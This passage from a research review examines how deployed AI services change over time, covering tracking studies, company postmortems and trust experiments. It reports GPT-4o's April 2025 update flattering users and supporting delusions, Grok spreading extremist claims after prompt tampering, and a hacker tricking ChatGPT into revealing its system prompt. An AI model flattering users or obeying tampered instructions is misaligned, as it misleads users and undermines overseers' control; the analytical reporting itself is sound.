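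*DelusionEval* (August 2026) also compares named models but gives intervals for its main comparisons. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour 18.4 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, with an interval from 14.6 to 22.2. The interval was calculated by resampling the 16 participants whose conversations were used in the comparison, and then each participant's conversations. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm in 16.6 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 30.0, GPT-4.1 in 20.3 and GPT-5.4 in 70.0.

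### Daily answers during an election

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of more than 12,000 prompts. Some questions, such as those about how the election process works, had answers that the campaign should not affect. Others asked about the candidates or the likely result. The project cost about $33,000.

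To compare so many free-text answers, the team converted each one into an embedding. They then measured how far each day's embedding $e_t$ was from $\bar{e}$, the average embedding of that model's answers to the same question over the whole period:

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{e_t \cdot \bar{e}}{\|e_t\|\,\|\bar{e}\|}$$

A lasting change in a model's answers can appear as a step in a graph of these distances. Cen and colleagues point out steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October step affected only GPT-4o and occurred because the alias `gpt-4o` moved from its May snapshot to its August one between 2 and 3 October. The user on OpenAI's developer forum had been trying to find out when this switch happened.

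Neither September step matches an announced update. On 3 September, the answers of several Claude and GPT models changed at once, mostly on questions about predictions and exit polls, while those of Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The changes were small. Before that date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how men and women would vote, saying accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards, it typically apologised before declining. In late September, it began adding to one answer that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican.

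The design rules out some causes. Most of the models had no internet access, so news about the campaign could not have reached them. The temperature was zero, which removes deliberate randomness. Rounding differences may still explain why answers fluctuated from day to day, but they would not normally cause a sudden, lasting change unless something in the serving system changed. New weights are an unlikely cause for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the team requested dated snapshots of both. For the GPT models, the team used aliases, so OpenAI could have changed the weights.

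A provider could also have changed its safety filters or serving software. Cen and colleagues suggest that developers may have adjusted safeguards in response to campaign events, which would fit with the changes being concentrated in answers to questions about predictions. But answers about the election process may have been steadier simply because they consist of settled facts.

For 3 September, a change in the researchers' own software is at least as plausible as changes to the models. It would be a coincidence for two competing companies to change several models on the same day. The team's requests to a third company, Perplexity, also switched to a differently named model that day, which suggests that someone may have edited the querying software. The team ran a version of GPT-4o with web search through separate software, and it showed no step on 3 September, although it did show one on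 2 October, when the alias moved. This evidence isn't conclusive, because variation in the search results could hide a small step.

To save money, the team cut answers off after 128 tokens, which caused at least one misleading pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search often used those tokens to restate the question, so its answers looked artificially alike and showed no steps. GPT-4o with web search had an extra step around 11 October, when more of its answers were incomplete.

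The choice of reference also affects which steps are visible. If a model changes once, exactly halfway through the study, the average lies midway between its old and new answers, so both are equally far from it and the graph shows no step. The halfway point here was about 17 September, so a single change on 24 September would produce a step less than half as high as the same change on 2 October. Using the first week's average as a fixed reference would avoid this problem.

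### Hourly checks of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues checked models more often but collected much less from each. They used log-probability tracking, looking for changes in the probabilities of a reply's first token. They sent requests every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. They followed each endpoint for about 12 weeks on average.

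The team had no list of real changes to check the results against, so they used a strict rule. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses from an endpoint with the 24 before them, in effect one day with the previous day. They flagged a change only if the result was at least 12 standard deviations above its average over the last 100 comparisons and the average shift in log-probability was also above 1.0. A shift of 1.0 means a token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

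The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. In the table, one endpoint-year equals following one endpoint for a year.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
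| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Models with public weights accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Most of the endpoints served such models, so they would account for most changes even if all endpoints changed equally often. The changes still show that publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a stable service, because each host chooses its own software, hardware and numerical precision.

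The rates for individual providers are uncertain because the numbers are small. OpenAI had no suspected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but if changes occur independently, this is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 per endpoint-year. The 37 changes are not all separate events, since two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Some may also have made little difference to users. On one Chutes endpoint, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

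In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about changes detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed a particular change, so the strict rule is the main reason to think that most of the 37 detected changes were real.

The rule also misses many changes. Log-probability tracking can detect very small changes in laboratory tests, but the rule's threshold of 1.0 excludes all but large ones. Because the rule compares each day only with the day before, it can also miss slow drift. Comparing the stored responses with those from the first week could reveal such drift, as could a CUSUM chart, which the team suggest as an improvement.

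This tracking was possible because it cost little. DailyBench, an earlier tracker, ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. But log-probability tracking depends on providers accepting requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through the gateway OpenRouter. OpenAI's own API still accepted requests for one token.

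### What the interval between tests can show

Two readings cannot show whether a score changed in a single jump or many small steps, but a third reading between them would help. If a score fell by 30 points between mid-August and early October, a steady decline would have lowered it by about 15 points halfway through, while a single drop would have lowered it by either 0 or 30. Further readings would also show whether the fall lasted, since a temporary fault might have affected one of the two original readings.

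Testing a model more often does not have to mean collecting more answers. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 answers over 100 days, and the model's success rate, near 50 per cent, changes halfway through. If the tester collects 500 answers on the first day and 500 on the last, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points. If the tester collects ten a day instead, each daily rate has a standard error of about 16 points, but there are still 500 answers from before the change and 500 from after it. The tester can then measure the change almost as precisely and also estimate when it happened. However, searching through many possible dates creates more chances of a false alarm, and a fault lasting two days would affect only 20 answers, which may be too few to detect it.

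| Data | Readings | How closely they date a change | Gradual or abrupt? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 | Two versions | Not applicable, since each version was fixed | Cannot tell | A new version, with part of the effect traced to formatting and skipped reasoning |
| GPT-5 alias, 2025 | Two dates | Within about two months | Cannot tell | Not identified |
| Election questions, 2024 | Almost daily | Within about a day | Can tell, if the change is larger than the daily noise | Known for one of three dates |
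| 189 endpoints, 2025 | Hourly | Within about a day under the rule used | The rule finds only abrupt changes | None confirmed by a provider |

A precise date narrows the search for a cause. Cen and colleagues used it to match the October step to the `gpt-4o` alias, and the match is convincing because no other model changed that day. Comparing hosts can also help. If the same open model changes at one host but not at another, the cause probably lies with the first host.

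Cen and colleagues published the answers they collected, so other researchers can check when the September steps occurred. Several things could have changed on the same day, so to find out why the steps occurred, researchers would also need a history of the team's querying software and the providers' records of what they changed.

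## Company reports that trace a change to its cause

Providers sometimes publish a postmortem, a report that explains what went wrong, after a fault that many users notice. Anthropic has published two about Claude, OpenAI gave two accounts of one ChatGPT update, and xAI gave shorter explanations of changes in its chatbot, Grok. All of these accounts draw on records that outsiders never see, such as deployment dates and server logs.

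### Three faults in Claude's servers, 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual criticism, but it opened an investigation in late August when the complaints became more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that serve the model.

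The first was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing some servers to run Sonnet 4 with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. The often-quoted figure of 16 per cent is the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected in the worst hour, on 31 August.

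A low error rate per request can still affect many people. About 30 per cent of the active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period. If every message had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one error. In practice, follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers for a whole conversation while others got none.

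The second bug began on 25 August with a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

The third bug was in the step that chooses the next token. Before drawing a token at random, Anthropic's software discards the very unlikely ones, and it used a fast approximate method to find the most probable ones to keep. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes lost the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. But the workaround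 had also been hiding a bug that could make the approximate method return completely wrong tokens for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic confirmed this third bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change in that model on 4 September. It reversed the change in Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

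Users' reports contradicted each other because the faults overlapped. Someone who used Opus 4.1 through Amazon's cloud service encountered none of the faults, while someone who used Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own API could have encountered two or three. The symptoms also differed, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which leaves its score on a task unchanged. The tests were also noisy. If misrouting affected 0.8 per cent of requests and lowered their success rate by 10 points, the overall rate would fall by only 0.08 points. In the earlier support bot example, detecting a fall that small would take nearly six million answers per period. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at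 first connected them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic corrected the routing, switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live service as well as before releases.

### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, forgot what it was doing and repeated itself. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced these complaints to three changes in the harness. Anthropic said the API was unaffected.

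| Change | Dates live | Who met it | Why Anthropic let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| A caching bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour | It passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test |
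| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Weeks of testing on a narrower set of evaluations showed no loss |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. It announced the change in a dialog box, but not everyone took it in. One programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that he learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived". Anthropic then made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium effort. It restored the higher default after further complaints.

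The caching bug came from a change meant to save money and time. Anthropic temporarily stores the processed text of a conversation so that the next request costs less. After a long break the stored copy is gone and the whole conversation needs processing again, so Anthropic decided to shorten it by removing old reasoning once, when the user returned. The bug repeated the removal on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated removals also stopped requests from matching the stored copy, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

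Anthropic took more than a week to find this bug. It occurred only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 is wordier than its predecessor. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is the weakest of the three causal claims, because Anthropic gives no margin of error and one low result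 among many evaluations could be partly chance. Removing the instruction was still sensible, since doing so had little downside.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would test every change to the system prompt on each model separately. Changes that might make a model less intelligent would be released gradually, after a waiting period. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits.

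### How sudden changes can look like a gradual decline

Each of the three changes took effect on a single day, yet Anthropic writes that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". The example below shows how, using Anthropic's dates and invented sizes. Suppose Claude Code normally succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks. Lower effort reduces the success rate by 5 points on the 60 per cent of requests that use the default, the caching bug by 20 points on the 20 per cent of requests in resumed sessions, and the length instruction by 3 points on all requests.

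| Dates | Active changes | Average success | User A: default effort, never leaves a session idle | User B: high effort, always works in resumed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 March | None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4–25 March | Effort | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 26 March–6 April | Effort and caching | 73% | 75% | 60% |
| 7–9 April | Caching | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| 10–15 April | None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
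| 16–19 April | Length | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| From 20 April | None | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Between early March and early April, the average falls by 3 points and then by 4. If weekly scores fluctuate by a few points, these two drops are hard to distinguish from a steady decline. But on 8 April, User A would report that the problem was over, while User B would report that it was as bad as ever.

Complaints can also keep increasing when the fault itself does not change. If each day a tenth of the users who had not yet encountered the caching bug returned to an idle session, 10 per cent of users would have encountered it after one day, 41 per cent after five and 65 per cent after ten. The number of people affected would rise for more than a week, so the bug would seem to be spreading even though it began all at once.

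Splitting the data by effort setting and by whether the session had been idle would show distinct steps instead of a gradual slope. Anthropic has the data to do this for all its users, but a customer can do it only for their own sessions.

### One team's session logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. In early April she filed a complaint on Claude Code's public GitHub page, arguing that the tool "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks" (TechRadar, 2026). Ben Vanik, who worked with her on the analysis, posted the same figures in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The figures cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote the text of the post from Vanik's data.

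| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are counts of recorded actions, so they do not depend on anyone's memory of how good earlier answers were. They suggest that the model had begun to edit code without first checking the surrounding code.

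The timing of the decline does not fit Anthropic's account well. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, and were at 2.5 in the week of 2 March. Most of the decline came before 4 March, when the first of Anthropic's three changes took effect. The logs end on 1 April, so they include less than a week of the caching bug and cannot be used to check whether the fixes restored the old behaviour.

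Changes in the work, rather than in the tool, may explain part of the decline. The ratio had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks, both of which are in the analysis's good period. It may fall as a project moves from reading existing code to writing new code. The good period also contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the bad one, and Vanik had lost most of his January logs. In early March he began running ten or more sessions at once, up from one to three, which could explain some of the extra interruptions but not the fall in mid-February.

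The count from Vanik's stop hook deserves less weight than it received. The hook was a small program that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and made Claude keep working. It fired 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March and never before. But Vanik built the hook in response to such phrases and added each one after a specific incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that the hook was not yet running. The total also doesn't match the listed categories, which add up to 149, or the daily counts, which add up to 176.

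Vanik's analysis also links the decline to a change in early March that hid the model's reasoning from users. Hidden reasoning leaves a code in the log whose length closely tracks the length of the reasoning. By that estimate, the median reasoning length was about 560 characters just before the change and 600 after. Reasoning had shortened in February, from about 2,200 characters, but it did not shorten further when Anthropic hid it.

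A related suspicion was that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. As evidence, the analysis compares the typical length of reasoning codes in the hours when they were longest and shortest. The ratio between the two rose from 2.6 to 8.8, but the two highest hourly figures come from only 13 and 50 samples. Without them the ratio stays at 2.6, so the data are weak evidence of rationing.

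### What Anthropic's staff said at the time

Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning: the lower default effort, which he dated to 3 March, and adaptive thinking, introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, in which the model determines how long it reasons. He explained how to change both settings. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's blog post about the episode, he also closed Laurenzo's complaint as "completed".

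About five hours later, bcherny reported on five transcripts from another user, who had high effort switched on for every request, so the default was not the cause. He said Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as an API version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off while his team investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, and another said the results were still poor.

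Adaptive thinking is the only one of these changes whose date fits the February decline in Vanik's logs. Anthropic's final account does not mention it, either as a cause or as a possible cause that the company had ruled out. The decline therefore remains partly unexplained.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company first implied that users were largely responsible, then said that it had made some changes for their benefit and listed them in its changelog, and finally admitted three mistakes. Some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Willison (2026) took the final account as confirmation that the complaints were based on real problems and that the models themselves were not to blame.

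### Benchmarks that seemed to confirm the decline

Some outside tests cited at the time could not have detected these faults. On 12 April, the makers of BridgeBench, a set of tests for AI models, announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy on their hallucination test had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent within a week. BeInCrypto reported that Paul Calcraft, a computer scientist, had objected that the first test used 6 tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent. In bratao's forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops* (2026), a commenter added that the site did not show how many runs were done, and that a model's answers vary between runs.

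Anthropic's timeline also leaves a fall on 12 April unexplained. According to the timeline, the company had restored the effort default and fixed the caching bug before that date, and it did not add the length instruction until 16 April.

Nolan also cites figures from two security companies. Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 50 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. These differences of one or two percentage points are between models, so they do not show that any one model got worse over time. Dave Kennedy, the head of TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code. That is a far larger effect than any in Anthropic's account, and judging it would require knowing the number of tasks, the scoring method and the normal variation between weeks.

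### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea from users and even to support delusions. Researchers call this sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

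OpenAI explained the episode twice. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not mention any warnings before the release. Willison (2025) criticised this account as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May. OpenAI's reinforcement learning scores each answer with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

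Before the release, the standard evaluations had looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone than about flattery, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was also a flawed check because its measures included thumbs ratings, the kind of feedback that had helped to cause the problem.

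The rollback is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it is less certain which part. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that the changes "may have played a part". A firmer answer would require training versions with and without the new reward signal, much as Ciaperoni and colleagues used placebo versions, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator looked for the cause in ChatGPT's system prompt. He said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing the prompt during the episode, and he compared it with the one used after the rollback (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency measure before it restored the old model, so a difference between the two prompts could be part of the repair rather than the cause.

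OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not actively announced it. The company promised to announce even small updates, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

### Altered instructions in Grok

Grok answers users' questions on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Gizmodo quotes xAI as saying that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 that morning, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who made it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor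 Grok's answers around the clock, and began publishing its system prompts on GitHub.

xAI's explanation covered only one episode. When Grok then questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the May change was responsible. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which accidentally reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company says it ran ablations and identified three lines in the instructions as responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are "politically correct", and another to reflect the tone of the post it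 was answering. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt.

Because xAI now published its prompts, outsiders could compare this account with them. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the weekend of 4 July, days before the update, xAI had added a public instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The two explanations are compatible. If removing the old lines stopped the behaviour, those lines were necessary for it, but the newer instruction may have been necessary too. Testing each set of lines alone and then both together would show whether the behaviour required both.

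### Who holds the records

Companies can roll back an update, remove one line of a prompt at a time and look up the settings behind an individual answer, which no outsider can do. Company accounts are most believable when they admit something embarrassing. For example, OpenAI did not have to reveal that it had overruled its testers, nor did Anthropic have to reveal that its code reviews had missed a serious bug.

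The reports are weaker on motives. Many users suspected that Anthropic had cut quality because it was short of computing power. In 2025 the company wrote that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades them. Setting the default effort to medium fits the second statement only if "model" means the weights. Anthropic knew from its own tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results, and it chose that setting to reduce delays and help users stay within their limits. It also told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure. This doesn't prove that a shortage of computing power caused the decision, but the records that could rule it out are private.

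A company also chooses which changes its report covers. *Thinking Depth Regression* describes another change, on 6 March, when Claude Code began to keep most stored conversation text for five minutes instead of an hour. A user found this by examining nearly 120,000 of his own requests. The change affected cost more than the quality of answers, and Anthropic's final account omits it. The same blog post quotes Cherny as saying, around 12 April, that Anthropic had ruled out faults in the harness as the reason usage limits were draining so fast. Eleven days later, Anthropic blamed the caching bug for reports of this problem. Cherny may have meant only the complaints that continued after the fix on 10 April.

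The largest gap in this evidence is the incidents that never led to a report, so published postmortems cannot show how often deployed systems change or what the typical cause is. In every case here, users complained publicly before the company explained. Faults that anyone could recognise in a single reply, such as Grok's posts or ChatGPT's flattery, lasted from hours to a few days. The misrouting of Claude requests, which made some answers somewhat worse, lasted about six weeks. Still milder faults may never attract enough complaints to start an investigation, and users have no reason to complain about a change that improves answers.

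Users depend less on a company's account of a change when the product records it as it happens. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, came with programs that screened each prompt for sensitive topics. Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry but not in the answer. Evaluators could use the logs to tell the two models' answers apart, but anyone who read only the answers could have mistaken the older model's work for a decline in the new one.

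## Experiments on how trust responds to errors, reversals and updates

Some customers said they cancelled their subscriptions during the 2026 problems with Claude Code, and repairing the tool would not necessarily bring them back. A common explanation is that trust is easier to lose than to gain. That idea combines three claims:

- A bad event lowers trust more than a comparable good event raises it.
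- Trust takes longer to recover than it took to fall.
- A reversal costs more trust when nobody explains it than when users get a reason.

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a failure might greatly reduce people's trust in a system, and a convincing message might then restore all of it within minutes.

### Slovic's argument and its limits

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic made the best-known case that bad events affect trust more than good ones. He asked students how much different news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in the people running it. They said bad news would change it much more than good news would.

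Slovic gave several reasons. Bad events are usually specific and visible, whereas good management often consists of nothing going wrong. People also give bad events more weight and find sources of bad news more believable. Finally, distrust sustains itself because people who distrust an organisation avoid contact that might change their minds, and they interpret later events with suspicion.

Much of Slovic's explanation for why trust is easier to lose than to gain also applies to chatbots. Users remember an invented legal citation better than a hundred correct ones, and someone who has cancelled a subscription never sees the repaired version. However, some of the difference Slovic found between the effects of good and bad news may reflect the events he chose, because it is hard to say what good news about a nuclear plant would be equal in size to an accident.

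Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but this asymmetry was not fixed, because the effect of the news also depended on what people already thought of the technology.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple model shows how a large loss and a slow recovery fit together. All the numbers in it are invented. Trust, $T$, runs from 0 to 1. A good interaction closes 5 per cent of the gap between current trust and full trust, and a bad one removes 30 per cent of current trust:

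$$T_{\text{after good}} = T + 0.05\,(1 - T) \qquad\qquad T_{\text{after bad}} = 0.7\,T$$

If trust starts at 0.80, a good interaction raises it to 0.81 and a bad one lowers it to 0.56. Each good interaction closes a twentieth of the remaining gap to full trust (1.0), so it takes 16 good interactions to get from 0.56 back to 0.80. If an explanation halved the initial loss from 30 to 15 per cent, trust would fall to 0.68 and recover after 10 good interactions.

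The same rules give the opposite result when trust is low. When trust is 0.10, a good interaction adds 0.045 and a bad one removes 0.03. An experiment on sceptics could therefore find that good interactions change trust more than bad ones, even if sceptics follow the same rules as everyone else.

A strong reaction to one failure can also be reasonable. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a system is sound and fails 1 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance that it is faulty and fails 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one success should raise the user's confidence that the system is sound from 80 to 85 per cent, while one failure should lower it from 80 to 12 per cent. Returning to 80 per cent would then take ten successes in a row. A failure is more informative than a success when failures are supposed to be rare, so evidence that trust falls faster than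 it rises does not, by itself, show that people are biased.

### What people say and what they do

Researchers mainly measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, or by observing whether people rely on it. These measures can differ. An employee may use a tool they distrust to meet a deadline, and a user may rate a chatbot highly but check everything it writes.

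Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, measured reliance with a quantity called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If someone first estimates 40 per cent, hears that the AI estimates 80 and settles on 60, their weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a negative value means they moved away from it.

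The 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Some of them learned the real outcome after each prediction. This feedback increased reliance on the AI more than explanations of its reasoning did, although it hardly made people's predictions more accurate. Because the feedback included the AI's mistakes as well as its successes, the increase suggests that mistakes don't always lower reliance much more than successes raise it. But when people followed the AI and it turned out to be further off than their own first guess, they relied on it less in later predictions and often moved away from its advice.

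### Errors and recovery

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used bets to study how trust changes after a run of errors. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then saw the result.

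On normal questions, the AI was right 70 per cent of the time and more confident when it was right. One group had ten normal questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with high confidence, then 45 normal ones. Their average bet was about 5 cents, compared with 7 in a group that saw only normal questions. An analysis comparing each person's bets with their own earlier ones estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. Five correct answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

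The team then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Average bet after question 40 (cents) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Earnings after the errors (cents) | 207 | 188 | 193 | 158 | 147 | 118 |

The paper emphasises that as few as five such answers had a lasting effect, but three were enough to lower bets significantly. The drop after one was not statistically significant. Errors beyond the fifth did not lower bets further, though earnings kept falling. With five errors, bets were no higher after question 40 than before it, which is good evidence that recovery was slow within a session. But the experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it cannot show whether people would still have been cautious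 the next day.

The loss also spread from one subject to the other. When the system gave confidently wrong answers only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. A fault in one kind of task may therefore make users more cautious about tasks on which the system has not changed.

The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. People bet on their own judgement of each answer, so someone who was sure the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. A lower bet shows that people had become less sure when to believe the AI. The experiment also had no group that saw five unusually good answers, so it doesn't test whether a bad event has more effect than an equally large good one.

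In a closer test, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people the same 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods with labels from a simulated classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. About half of each group had studied entomology. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

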